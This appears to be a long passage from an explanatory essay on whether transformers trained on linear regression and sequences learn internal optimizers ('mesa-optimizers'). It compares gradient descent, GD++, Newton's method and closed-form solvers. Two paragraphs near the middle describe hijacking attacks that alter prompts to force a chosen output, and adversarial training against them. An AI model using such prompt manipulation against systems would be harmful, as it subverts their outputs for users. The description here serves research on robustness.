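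Their formulas also show how weak the resulting optimizer can be. With ten inputs and ten examples, as in the 2022 experiment, and normally distributed inputs of variance 1, the divisor is 2.1. The trained layer therefore removes 1/2.1, or about 48%, of the squared error from always predicting zero. Least squares would remove all of it, because ten noiseless examples are enough to determine ten coefficients.

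Even with an endless prompt, the layer would still predict only 48% of the correct value, because training on short prompts has set its weights to scale predictions down. Training on 100 examples per prompt would reduce the divisor to 1.11. More generally, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/M for a test prompt of M examples and 1/N² for training prompts of N examples.

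### When the inputs change

The trained layer still predicts well on some kinds of unfamiliar prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed that it predicts about as well as the best linear fit when the labels contain noise or come from a curved function instead of a straight line, provided that the prompts are long enough in training and testing. It also predicts well when the queries come from a different distribution than the examples.

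But the layer predicts poorly when the distribution of the examples' inputs changes. If all the inputs double in size and the hidden coefficients stay the same, the predictions become about four times too large. This happens because the preconditioner is stored in the weights and reflects the variances in the training data, not those in the prompt.

The two-point prompt shows the same effect. Doubling its inputs and labels gives (2, 4) and (4, 6), and the best slope is still 1.6. For a query of 6, the layer with a step size of 0.1 now predicts 0.1 × (48 + 144) = 19.2, while least squares predicts 9.6. The layer's prediction was half the least-squares prediction before the doubling and is now double it. Its implied slope of 3.2 fits the examples no better than a slope of zero. If the inputs were any larger, the step would make the fit worse than taking no step.

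So whether the layer is a weak mesa-optimizer depends on the prompt. Its step usually reduces the squared error on prompts like those in training, but increases it on prompts with much larger inputs. This is a serious limitation, though it also helps identify the algorithm. The trained layer in the 2022 experiment failed on larger inputs in the same way as gradient descent with a fixed step size, whereas a least-squares solver would have handled them.

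Varying the inputs' variances during training does not fix this for a single layer. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum, but the layer has to use one preconditioner for every prompt, so even the best weights available do not solve the problem. In one of their examples, where the variances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the layer's average prediction is only a third of the correct value, even with very long prompts. Larger transformers with more layers did better in the same paper's experiments, though they still fell short of least squares when the inputs were largest.

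### One sudden drop, or several

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) follows the layer through training. It compares merging the key and query matrices, as most theorists do, with keeping them separate, as real transformers do.

With merged matrices, training can stop only at a global minimum or at the point where all the relevant weights are zero, which is unstable. A layer that starts with very small weights therefore stays near zero for a while before the loss drops once, abruptly. The delay is longer for smaller starting weights, but it grows only with the logarithm of one over their size. The example with u and v behaves the same way, because each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, which is slow while both are small. This probably also explains the long delays that von Oswald and colleagues saw with some seeds.

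With separate matrices, the number of resting places rises to 2 to the power of the number of input directions. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained a layer with four directions, whose variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from six random starts. They used the simplest kind of head, which can handle only one direction. The loss fell in four separate drops, and at each drop another head aligned with one of the directions, beginning with the one of greatest variance. Between drops, the layer approximately performed regression on the directions it had learned so far and ignored the rest, which is a standard method called principal component regression.

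Even a quarter of the algorithm is useful here, because it fits the direction in which the inputs vary most, and each further piece reduces the loss again. This bears on the worry Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019 that gradient descent might never assemble an optimizer because half of an optimization algorithm is useless. But regression is a favorable example, since it splits into directions that a layer can learn separately, and many search algorithms have no such parts.

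The same paper also reports single or multiple drops with softmax attention, again depending on whether the matrices are merged. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares training a softmax layer on finite prompts with training a linear layer on infinitely long ones. Results for linear attention may therefore carry over to softmax when prompts are long, although the comparison only concerns a single layer trained on regression.

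### Could the layer have learned anything else?

A skeptic may reply that the layer consists of only a few matrix multiplications, so perhaps something like a gradient step was bound to appear.

One version of this objection wrongly treats the whole layer as a fixed matrix multiplication. If a fixed linear formula predicted the query's label from all the numbers in the prompt, reversing the sign of every number in the examples would reverse their contribution to the prediction. But the same line through the origin fits (−1, −2), (−2, −3) as well as it fits (1, 2), (2, 3), so the correct prediction at 3 is still 4.8. The formula can give the same answer to both prompts only if the examples contribute nothing, which means it can't learn from them.

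Linear attention avoids this problem because it multiplies inputs by labels, so two reversed signs cancel. Zhang, Singh and colleagues make this precise by showing that the layer is equivalent to a linear network whose inputs are products of three numbers from the prompt.

A better version of the objection is that, even granting this, there is little left for training to determine. With ten inputs, the prediction depends on 121 entries of the merged matrices. In the one-step construction, 110 of these are zero and ten of the others are equal. Training has to find that pattern, but once the unhelpful products are gone, any setting of the remaining weights multiplies the gradient by some matrix. The layer would therefore take something that could be called a preconditioned step even with random weights.

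The architecture sets the general form of the calculation, and training sets the direction and size of the step so that it reduces squared error. With the sign reversed, the layer would predict −2.4 for the two-point prompt, and the step would increase the error. With a random matrix, the step would go in an arbitrary direction.

Mahankali and colleagues provide the strongest support for the skeptic. They proved that, under mild conditions, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model even when the training labels come from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. They suggest this is probably because the architecture prevents the layer from exploiting more complex structure in the labels.

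The same kind of layer learns something other than a gradient step when it has few training prompts. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training equations exactly for a finite number of prompts. They fixed the value weights, which leaves 110 trainable weights when there are ten inputs. With ten training prompts, the layer fitted those prompts almost perfectly, but its error on new prompts rose during training. With 100 prompts, the error on new prompts fell steadily. As the number of prompts increased, the learned matrix came to resemble the identity matrix, which the gradient-step construction uses.

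In their 2022 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues also trained their layer repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. The layer did not match gradient descent when the set was very small, but matched it almost perfectly with more than about 2,000 problems. Because a few thousand is not many, they took this as a sign that the architecture strongly favors gradient descent. The failure on very small sets also shows that the architecture is not sufficient on its own to produce gradient descent. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes the ability of softmax attention with several heads to learn in context to the architecture and the data together.

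The objection is therefore partly right. Hubinger and colleagues asked in 2019 whether training would build an optimizer when it could have stored a collection of heuristics instead. A layer with about a hundred relevant weights cannot store a large collection, so given plentiful data, there is no serious alternative to the gradient step. Finding a gradient step in this layer is weak evidence about which of the two training would produce in a network that could implement either.

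The convergence proofs don't change that, but they make the finding more dependable. Five seeds gave matching results, which doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate, whereas the theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett covers every starting point that meets its conditions. The theorem assumes unlimited data and infinitely small steps, but the experiments reached the same weights with finite batches, ordinary step sizes and separate key and query matrices. For this layer and task, then, gradient descent produces a weak mesa-optimizer about as reliably as it produces any other result.

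## Deeper transformers trained on linear regression

A single linear attention layer can't solve most regression prompts because it can't divide. Repeated multiplication and addition can approximate division to any desired accuracy, and stacked layers can carry out these steps because each layer starts from the previous layer's result. Trained deep networks predict almost as well as least squares on data like their training data. But deep networks can also implement many different procedures, and researchers have disagreed about which one training produces.

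### Predictions close to least squares

In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained a network with 12 layers, eight heads per layer, 9.5 million weights and ordinary softmax attention. They scaled its squared error so that always predicting zero would give an error of 1. With 20 noiseless examples, least squares recovers all 20 hidden coefficients and has an error of zero. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

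The network also shared a weakness of least squares. Garg and colleagues trained it on labels without noise, and when they added noise at test time, its error peaked near 20 examples. Least squares has a similar peak because it fits the noise exactly when there are as many examples as coefficients. With fewer than 20 examples, many sets of coefficients fit the prompt perfectly, and least squares by convention picks the one with the smallest norm. The gradient of the network's prediction with respect to the query pointed in almost the same direction as that solution.

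Training was less reliable than these results suggest. As with a single layer, the loss often stayed flat for a long time before dropping sharply. On problems with 50 inputs, it barely moved in 500,000 training steps without a curriculum. With a curriculum that began with five varying inputs and added one every 2,000 steps, the network came close to the best possible loss. Whether gradient descent finds a solver in a reasonable time can therefore depend on the order of the training problems.

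Akyürek and colleagues, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which textbook method a trained network's predictions resemble most. Their main network had 16 layers and learned problems with eight inputs. On noiseless data, its predictions were close to those of least squares and much less close to those of a single gradient step or a nearest-neighbor lookup. The researchers then added noise to the training data. In this setting, the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden coefficients. At every noise level they tried, the network matched ridge regression most closely at this penalty. When the ratio was 1/4, the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of ridge regression with that penalty was 0.000033, compared with 0.0015 for least squares.

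They also varied the number of layers, again without noise. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers matched least squares.

These results could come from one iterative method that gets further in deeper networks, although Akyürek and colleagues describe them as a series of phase transitions between three algorithms as the network grows. Gradient descent that stops early shrinks its estimates much as ridge regression does. In the two-point prompt (1, 2), (2, 3), two gradient descent steps of size 0.1 give a slope of 1.2, and so does ridge regression if the penalty raises the divisor from 5 to 6⅔.

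Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small extra networks that predict a chosen quantity from the vectors at each layer. In a network trained on four-input problems, the probes could recover the sum of inputs times labels around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12, the order in which a solver would compute them. However, a probe can recover information that the network never uses. Gradient descent and the closed-form solution also both start from the sum of inputs times labels, so finding that sum doesn't show which method the network uses.

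### Three update rules

A common notation makes the competing accounts easier to compare. Let S be the matrix of summed squares and products of the inputs, and let b be the sum of each input times its label. In the two-point prompt, S is 5, b is 8, and the least-squares slope is b/S.

| | Update at each step | Remaining error | Labels inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | w ← w − η(Sw − b) | Shrinks by a fixed factor | Change at every layer |
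| GD++ | The same step, plus x ← (I − γS)x for every input | Can shrink faster and faster | Change at every layer |
| Iterative Newton | M ← 2M − MSM, with w = Mb | Squares at each step | Stay the same until the end |

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear transformers with several layers generally did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, which is the natural extension of the one-layer result. They could describe these networks well by adding one operation to gradient descent, and they called the result GD++. In GD++, each layer updates the inputs, including the query, as well as the labels, and a number γ sets the size of the change to the inputs.

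Changing the inputs helps because it evens out their scale across directions. Suppose a prompt has two uncorrelated inputs whose squares sum to 4 and 1. With γ = 1/7, the first input shrinks to 3/7 of its size and the second to 6/7, so both sums of squares become 36/49. The next layer can then solve the whole problem with one gradient step. The same γ works if the sums are 1 and 4 instead, because the correction uses the prompt's own S. A preconditioner stored in the weights to suit the first prompt would stretch the wrong direction in the second.

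Iterative Newton takes a different route to the same answer, by improving an estimate M of the inverse of S. The rule contains no division. In the two-point prompt, M should approach 1/5, or 0.2. Starting from 0.1, it becomes 0.15, then 0.1875, then about 0.1992. The slopes that follow from these estimates, next to those of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, are:

| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
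|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.594 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 1.59998 |

Gradient descent halves the distance to 1.6 at each step, while Newton's method squares the fraction of the original distance that remains, so one half becomes a quarter, then 1/16, then 1/256. By the fifth row, Newton's method is as close as gradient descent would be after 16 steps, and each further step doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match it. Newton's method is called second-order because it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

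### What the intermediate layers show

Researchers can measure this difference in speed. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, repeated the training of Garg and colleagues. They then froze the network's weights and, at each layer, trained a new linear read-out to predict the label from that layer's vectors. They compared the errors of these predictions with the errors of each algorithm after each number of steps, and noted which number matched each layer best.

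Each layer from 3 to 9 made about as much progress as three Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match these layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The first two layers showed no such trend. They may be joining each input to its label, because the two arrive as separate tokens in this setup. Von Oswald and colleagues had found that a two-layer network given separate tokens reached the same loss as one gradient step, not two, and that its first layer became sensitive to the neighboring token just before the loss dropped.

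Fu and colleagues also trained on uneven inputs, with a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. They drew new directions for every prompt so that no preconditioner stored in the weights could help. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The 12-layer network still performed about as well as 21 Newton steps, as it had with even inputs.

These results rule out the idea that each layer of this network performs one step of plain gradient descent. They also rule out one step per layer with a fixed preconditioner, because that still shrinks the error by a constant factor at each step. But the results fit other methods besides Newton's. Fu and colleagues found the same straight-line match with BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the curvature, and they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method.

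They proved that a transformer can run Newton's method exactly. Their construction uses one layer per step, plus three layers to set up and five to read out the answer, and its vectors grow only in proportion to the number of inputs. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that two layers of linear attention alone can perform one Newton step for inverting a matrix. A trained layer that advances by three steps follows neither construction, so the proofs show that the architecture can run Newton's method but don't identify the algorithm that training produced.

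*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that GD++, with suitable settings, converges at a second-order rate, as Newton's method does. The inputs become more even with each layer, so later steps can remove a larger share of the error. Fu and colleagues accept this result and count it in favor of their own claim. The dispute over whether deep networks run "gradient descent" is partly about terminology, because GD++ contains a gradient step but doesn't converge like gradient descent.

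The contents of the layers might distinguish GD++ from Newton's method, even though speed can't. GD++ subtracts part of the prediction from the labels at every layer, so the stored labels should shrink toward zero. In Fu and colleagues' construction, the network leaves the labels unchanged while it improves M, and uses them only at the end. A researcher could check whether the labels shrink, then restore them partway through the network and see whether the final prediction changes as GD++ implies.

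The same task and the same kind of training can produce a quite different learner in another architecture. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. It learned to predict from the examples, but with a much higher error, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. Its predictions also didn't improve from layer to layer.

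### Was GD++ fitted after the fact?

The way GD++ was developed makes its good fit suspicious. Von Oswald and colleagues started from the hypothesis that each layer takes a gradient step, found that deeper networks did better than that, and added a term to account for the difference, tuning its strength, γ. For a five-layer network with different weights in every layer, they had to choose a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and many formulas would fit with enough adjustable numbers.

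But ten numbers are few compared with the 1,210 entries in such a network's merged matrices, and they reproduced the network's predictions almost perfectly across randomly drawn problems. The tuning also can't explain the similarity in the weights. In networks that apply one layer repeatedly, the trained matrices matched the gradient-descent construction except for extra values along the diagonal, which is where GD++ puts its change to the inputs. Averaging the trained weights with the GD++ weights gave a network that worked as well as either.

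The evidence is weaker for the five-layer network. Averaging the weights made the loss worse, except with some seeds. The researchers suspect that their correction for differences in scale was too simple, since each layer's scale affects the next in a deep network. The match also weakened on inputs far from the training range. The researchers clipped all values in both the network and the reference algorithm to between −10 and 10 after each step, which limited how far the two could diverge. The objection therefore has some force for this network but little for the repeated layer.

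GD++ also makes testable predictions, and Vladymyrov and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, found a case where one fails. They trained linear transformers on prompts with different amounts of noise. The best ridge penalty then differs between prompts, so a good solver has to estimate the noise from the examples. GD++ cannot do this, so it uses one compromise penalty for all prompts, and the trained transformers outperformed it.

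Their analysis attributes the advantage partly to a rescaling of the labels. With n examples and inputs spread evenly in all directions, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficients by roughly n/(n + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. For 20 examples, the factor is 1 without noise and 0.8 when the variance is 5. Noisier labels tend to have a larger sum of squares, which a layer can compute. The layer approximates the right factor by shrinking the labels more when this sum is large. The networks also had a term that resembles momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one.

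Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that every layer of any linear transformer, whatever its weights, keeps an implicit linear model of the labels. The architecture alone therefore guarantees that such a network can be described as updating a linear model. Training determined how the updates depend on the data, and it produced different rules for fixed and varying noise. That difference counts against the idea that deep attention layers default to one algorithm, and it makes "gradient descent" a loose description of what these networks do.

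### Where trained networks fall short of a solver

A least-squares routine in ordinary software works on nearly any data and gets the answer right to many digits. The trained networks do neither.

The network's error grew when Garg and colleagues multiplied the inputs in their test prompts by a constant. With 40 examples, it rose from 0.0006 to 0.043 when the inputs doubled, to 0.58 when they tripled, and to 0.30 when they shrank to a third. Least squares has zero error in all these cases. When the inputs had very uneven variances, the network kept up with least squares for the first ten examples, but then its error stopped falling.

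An iterative solver could still produce both failures. Iterative Newton needs a starting estimate, which in Fu and colleagues' construction is S times a number α stored in the weights. If α is 0.02, the estimate for the two-point prompt starts at 0.1 and converges. If the inputs double, S becomes 20, the first estimate is 0.4 instead of the correct 0.05, the next is −2.4, and the estimates diverge from there. With uneven inputs, a fixed number of steps would also be too few for the solver to converge in the directions of least variance. The tests do rule out exact least squares, and they show that the learned procedure depends on constants suited to its training data. Fu and colleagues' network handled uneven inputs well, but it had been trained on them.

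The second problem is precision. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* and its sequel reported that transformers fail to reach high numerical precision on this problem. The earlier results already suggested this, since a squared error of 0.0006 means predictions are typically off by about 2.4% of their usual size. Newton's method squares the relative error at each step, so one more step would reduce 2.4% to about 0.06%, and two more after that would reduce it to around a ten-trillionth. If each layer performed three Newton steps, one more layer would therefore be enough to reach that precision.

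Fu and colleagues observed that the last layers do improve more slowly, and they suggest that there is little pressure on the network to be exact once the error is so small. This is plausible, since perfecting the answer would lower the loss by only 0.0006. It also limits what the training can show, because gradient descent on the weights favors a procedure only as far as it reduces the loss. The network may have learned an approximation that resembles Newton's method where the errors are large but has no further steps that would reduce them.

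*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies hijacking attacks, in which an attacker alters the prompt to force a particular output. The attacks worked on both linear transformers and larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. Training on attacked prompts made the networks considerably more robust, even to attacks stronger than those used in training.

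Least squares is easy to hijack, so vulnerability alone doesn't count against a solver. To make least squares predict 15 for an input of 3 in the two-point prompt, an attacker only has to change the label of the second example from 3 to 11.5. Any other program that computes least squares will then also predict 15. A single gradient step of size 0.1 gives a prediction of only 7.5, so the attack does not transfer to it. Checking whether attacks transfer therefore tests whether two systems respond to the data in the same way.

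The attacks transferred poorly between the trained transformers and both least squares and a single gradient step. They also transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random seeds, although these predicted about equally well on ordinary prompts. An attacked prompt can lie far from the training data, where networks that agree on normal data may still differ. Two approximate versions of the same algorithm could also have different weak points. Neither least squares nor a single gradient step is the kind of algorithm that fits deep networks best, which is a second-order method stopped after a limited number of steps. Still, the poor transfer between seeds suggests that training reliably produced accurate predictors but apparently not the same algorithm each time, at least judging by their behavior on unusual prompts.

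### A network that divides

The accounts so far don't involve division. Most transformers, however, use layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the numbers in a token's vector from each number, then divides by their standard deviation. Designers include it to keep training stable, but studies of linear attention usually leave it out.

Layer normalization can also compute a slope. The numbers 8 and 5 from the two-point prompt can go into a vector as (5, 0.008, −0.008, −5), with the 8 scaled down by a factor of 1,000. This vector's average is zero, and its standard deviation is about 5/√2, determined almost entirely by the two large entries. A single division by the standard deviation turns the 0.008 into 0.0016 × √2, and multiplying by a constant stored in the weights gives the least-squares slope of 1.6 without any iterations.

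In July, Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, used this trick to build a small transformer by hand and then checked whether training would find the same solution. The task was to fit a line with both a slope and an intercept to 50 noisy points. The closed-form prediction for a query u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and labels. The network had two layers of linear attention with layer normalization, and only four numbers per token. Training included a sparsity penalty, which pushes unneeded weights toward zero and so makes the mechanism easier to see.

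If a network uses this method, the divisor in its second normalization should vary with V from prompt to prompt. Hagiwara trained ten networks and found that the correlation between the reciprocals of the divisor and V was above 0.9 in only two. The network with the lowest error had a correlation of 0.51, so good predictions did not require this mechanism. Even in the network Hagiwara analyzed most closely, where the correlation was 0.91, the formula didn't fully account for the output, and Hagiwara concludes that some other mechanism also contributes.

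The July construction mixed the query into the averages, which is harmless only when there are many examples. This flaw might explain the mismatch. In November, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) removed it by masking the query from the averages. Two of ten networks again had correlations above 0.9, and one of these, at 0.97, also had the lowest error of the ten. When Hagiwara fitted that network's output with a sum of candidate terms, the three terms of the closed-form solution had almost exactly the right coefficients and the others were close to zero. The fit explained 99.997% of the variance.

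That figure is weak evidence of how the network works inside, because both papers trained the networks to reproduce the least-squares prediction, and any network that had learned the task well would pass the same test. The predictions have a variance of about 2, so this network's average squared error of 0.000058 already implies a fit of about 99.997%. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size have almost the same error, 0.000061. Hagiwara points out that two layers may be too few for that many gradient steps, which is a reasonable argument for the closed form.

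The correlation with V is better evidence because it concerns the inside of the network. It would be stronger if someone changed the divisor by hand and showed that the slope changed in proportion. The November result makes a good case that training can find a closed-form solver, but it doesn't suggest that training does so reliably. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and the cutoff of 0.9 is arbitrary. The setup was also favorable, with a tiny network, a sparsity penalty and targets that revealed the answer.

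Such a network is as much a weak mesa-optimizer as one that reaches the same slope in 20 steps, because the weak definition, unlike the stricter 2019 one, doesn't require a visible search. A strict reader could add that Hagiwara's networks learned to output the solution of an optimization problem, which comes close to the meta-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues set aside.

The closed form is also the hardest of these solvers to retarget. Changing one line switches ordinary gradient descent to absolute error, but dividing C by V has no similar part to change, and absolute error has no comparable formula. Iterative Newton does work in steps, but those steps invert S, which solves the problem only because the objective is squared error. The methods that best match deep networks are therefore fast because they rely on squared error, which makes them less like a general-purpose search than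 the plain gradient descent that researchers first thought they had found.

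## Transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence

The regression studies scored networks on regression problems, so it is not very surprising that the networks learned to solve them. Developers instead train language models to predict each token from the ones before it. In their 2023 work on mesa-optimization, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers this way on sequences of numbers and found that the networks still appeared to fit linear models to the data in the prompt.

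### A regression problem inside each sequence

The sequences came from dynamical systems, which are rules for computing each state from the one before. In the simplest version, a state was a list of ten numbers, and the rule multiplied it by a matrix that rotated or reflected it, then added noise. Each sequence of 50 states had its own random matrix, so a network couldn't store the matrix in its weights and had to estimate it from the states so far.

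Least squares can predict the next item in a sequence if each item is treated as an input and the item after it as the label. The sequence 1, 2, 3 then gives the same two examples as the earlier prompt, (1, 2) and (2, 3), with 3 as the query, so the prediction is again 4.8. A person would probably say 4, but a line through the origin can't represent "add one". After only 1 and 2, there is one example, so the slope is 2 and the prediction is 4. Each new item adds an example, so the regression problem grows slightly at each position where the network makes a prediction.

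This setup partly answers the objection from Shen and colleagues that researchers train their models explicitly for in-context learning. The loss is ordinary next-item prediction, and nobody marks the inputs and labels. But the researchers designed the data so that a network can predict well only by estimating a new matrix from each sequence. The test is therefore less artificial than regression, though it still strongly favors a solver.

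### Pairing each item with the one before

In a plain sequence, each token's vector starts with a single item, so an early layer has to copy the previous item into it before a later layer can take a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues looked for this copying in a standard seven-layer transformer with softmax attention.

Linear probes trained on the output of the first attention layer at position 50 recovered item 49 almost perfectly, but their error rose quickly for earlier items. The attention scores, averaged over 2,048 sequences, showed the same pattern. The first layer attended almost only to the current and previous items, whatever the items were. Its output was also sensitive to changes in those two items. The attention scores and sensitivities show how the layer gets its output, so together with the probes they are good evidence about its mechanism.

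The copying also changed with the task. In a second set of experiments, each observation gave the network only five numbers, computed from a hidden state of 15. Determining such a state takes at least three observations, and more can help when there is noise. In networks trained on this task, probes could recover the previous four items instead of one.

Researchers had already found the same copying step in language models, where it is the first half of a circuit called an induction head. In the second half, a later layer finds an earlier token that matches the current one and predicts whatever followed it. After "Ms Dursley … Ms", an induction head would predict "Dursley". For the sequence 1, 2, 3, the best match for 3 by dot product is 2, so it would predict 3, the item that followed 2. This is essentially the earlier nearest-neighbor lookup, which also predicted 3.

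A layer that pairs items can therefore support either a lookup or a least-squares solver. Von Oswald and colleagues compared the two methods as the states grew from 4 numbers to 60, with four items of context for every number in a state. The error hardly changed for least squares but grew for a softmax-weighted lookup. Close matches are rare among long lists of random numbers, so a lookup has little to copy from. This comparison gives a reason why training might favor a solver, but it doesn't show what the later layers learned.

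### What the later layers compute

To study the later layers separately, the researchers first gave tokens that already contained pairs to networks with linear attention. A single trained layer again matched one gradient step. The match was closest when that step started from a stored guess at the matrix instead of from zero.

Deeper networks can't simply repeat this step. In the constructions for regression, each layer corrects all the labels using the current slope. But a next-item predictor has a mask that hides later items, so it can correct each label using only the pairs up to that point. With a step size of 0.1 and the sequence 1, 2, 3, the network would correct the first label using a slope of 0.2 and the second using a slope of 0.8. The next layer would then work with labels corrected using different slopes.

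Von Oswald and colleagues avoided this problem with a construction that changes the query instead of the pairs. For the sequence 1, 2, 3, the sum of squared inputs is 5 and the sum of inputs times labels is 8. Dividing the query, 3, by 5 gives 0.6, and multiplying that by 8 gives the least-squares prediction of 4.8. The layers approach 0.6 without dividing. Each layer adds 0.1 × (3 − 5z) to the current estimate z, which starts at 0 and becomes 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525. Multiplying these by 8 gives 2.4, 3.6 and 4.2, the same predictions that gradient descent produces after one, two and three steps. The full construction adds a term similar to momentum to speed this up.

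In a trained six-layer linear network, each head's two merged matrices had 3,200 entries in total and divided into blocks that were roughly multiples of the identity matrix. The researchers replaced each block with an exact multiple, which left 16 numbers per head. The compressed network performed almost as well as the original, and so did a network that averaged the original and compressed weights.

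This result is direct evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is gradient descent. The random matrices and starting states favor no direction, so treating directions differently wouldn't improve predictions, and one would expect many algorithms to produce blocks of this form. The researchers found the 16-number formula hard to interpret as an optimizer, so they turned to probes.

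The researchers used one set of probes to try to recover the next item (the target) from each layer. These probes improved with depth and context length. This is weak evidence, because the same would happen in almost any network that refines its prediction from layer to layer. A second set of probes, for what the researchers call the preconditioned input (0.6 in the example), also improved with depth and context length. This evidence is more specific, since there is no obvious reason to compute that quantity except to solve the regression problem. But it also fits other solvers that invert the same matrix, such as Newton's method.

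A control experiment makes the second set of probes more convincing, because it shows that they don't succeed on every transformer trained on linear sequences. The researchers trained networks on sequences that all shared one matrix, which the networks could store. The probes for the preconditioned input then barely improved with depth and were worse overall. The weights also had less structure, and even a single layer did much better than one gradient step.

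### Standard transformers

Both sets of probes gave similar results in standard transformers, which have softmax attention, layer normalization and feed-forward layers and receive one item per token. Softmax makes these networks harder to compare with constructions that only multiply and add, so von Oswald and colleagues tested how much it mattered by replacing one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs.

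When the states were long enough, replacing any single layer after the first with a linear one made little difference to the loss. The first layer could not be linear, which makes sense if its job is to copy exactly one previous item. Because the replacement changes the network itself, it gives more evidence about mechanism than a probe does. The result counts against the idea that later layers look up the best match, because that requires a strongly nonlinear softmax. But it doesn't show that the network would still work with all its later layers replaced at once, and a linear layer need not be part of a solver.

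The researchers also compared whole networks with their construction. As the context grew, the error of a three-layer transformer fell almost exactly as the error of three solver steps did, and the error of a seven-layer transformer matched that of seven steps. They had tuned the solver to predict well, not to resemble the network, so the suspicion that GD++ was fitted after the fact doesn't apply here. However, this evidence covers only the average error of the outputs.

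The number of layers doesn't quite match the construction either. The seven-step solver does six rounds of work on the query and then takes one gradient step, and the construction needs a separate attention layer for each of these seven steps. If the first of the network's seven layers only pairs items, six are left for the seven steps. The softmax and feed-forward layers could make up the difference, but then the network wouldn't be following the construction layer by layer.

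The comparison also held for a nonlinear system, in which each state passes through a fixed nonlinear function and is then multiplied by a matrix that differs between sequences. Early feed-forward layers learned features similar to the function, and the whole network predicted about as well as a solver given the true function. Such a network stores an approximation of the function and estimates only the matrix for each sequence, so it combines what Millidge calls amortized and direct optimization.

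Von Oswald and colleagues averaged their numerical results over five random seeds and found similar patterns across the three kinds of system, as well as in linear systems whose states shrink over time. This supports the claim that training reliably produces accurate predictors that behave like solvers on such data, but the evidence that they all use the same internal algorithm is weaker.

### Regression by a network that never trained on it

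If a network has learned to fit linear models to pairs of items, it should also be able to do some regression. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by giving trained networks prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where each label y was a hidden matrix times its input x and the inputs were unrelated to one another. The networks' predictions improved with enough examples in the prompt, although they had never been trained on such problems.

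But the error rose before it fell. The first layer pairs every item with the previous one, even when the two don't belong together. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the query is 3. The sequence is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and the network forms the pairs (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3). Only the first and third are real examples. Least squares on all four pairs gives a slope of about 1.17 and a prediction of 3.5, while the two real examples alone give 4.8.

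The wrong pairs act as noise because each links a label to an unrelated input. With only a few pairs, least squares can fit this noise closely, much as it did at the error peak Garg and colleagues found in their noisy regression prompts. As more examples arrive, the effects of the wrong pairs increasingly cancel out, while the correct pairs all fit the same matrix.

They never cancel completely, though. For the random problems in this test, least squares on all the pairs would approach half the correct matrix, because the correct pairs pull the estimate toward that matrix and the wrong pairs pull it equally hard toward zero. However long the prompt, the squared error would not fall below a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

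When the researchers ran least squares on the same mixture of right and wrong pairs, its error rose and fell much as the network's did. This comparison only involves outputs, but it is more informative than a match on the training task, because a solver that pairs every two neighbors would have to make this mistake, and learning to predict well would not by itself lead a network to make it.

Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the mistake considerably, without changing the network's weights, by training a single extra token to go between examples and separate each label from the next input. A trained prefix of 20 tokens helped further with the first few examples. Language models sometimes show the same early rise in error, and the researchers suggest wrong pairing as one possible cause.

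None of this makes the solver retargetable, because it still minimizes squared error over neighboring pairs, even when half of those pairs are meaningless.

### A proof that training converges

These experiments don't explain why training reaches a solver. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that it does in a simpler setting, a single linear attention layer whose tokens already contain pairs. The sequences follow

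x(t+1) = W x(t),

with no noise. The matrix W is diagonal, so each coordinate evolves separately, and its entries are random complex numbers of size 1. Each coordinate is therefore like a point that moves around a circle by the same angle at every step. The angles differ between coordinates and are redrawn for every sequence.

The proof makes two important assumptions. The first is that all the relevant weights start at zero except for two blocks that the one-step construction needs, which start as a and b times the identity matrix. The second is that, for the first item of each sequence, any product of up to four different coordinates in which one appears only once averages to zero, and certain higher averages are finite and the same for every coordinate. Coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero satisfy the second assumption.

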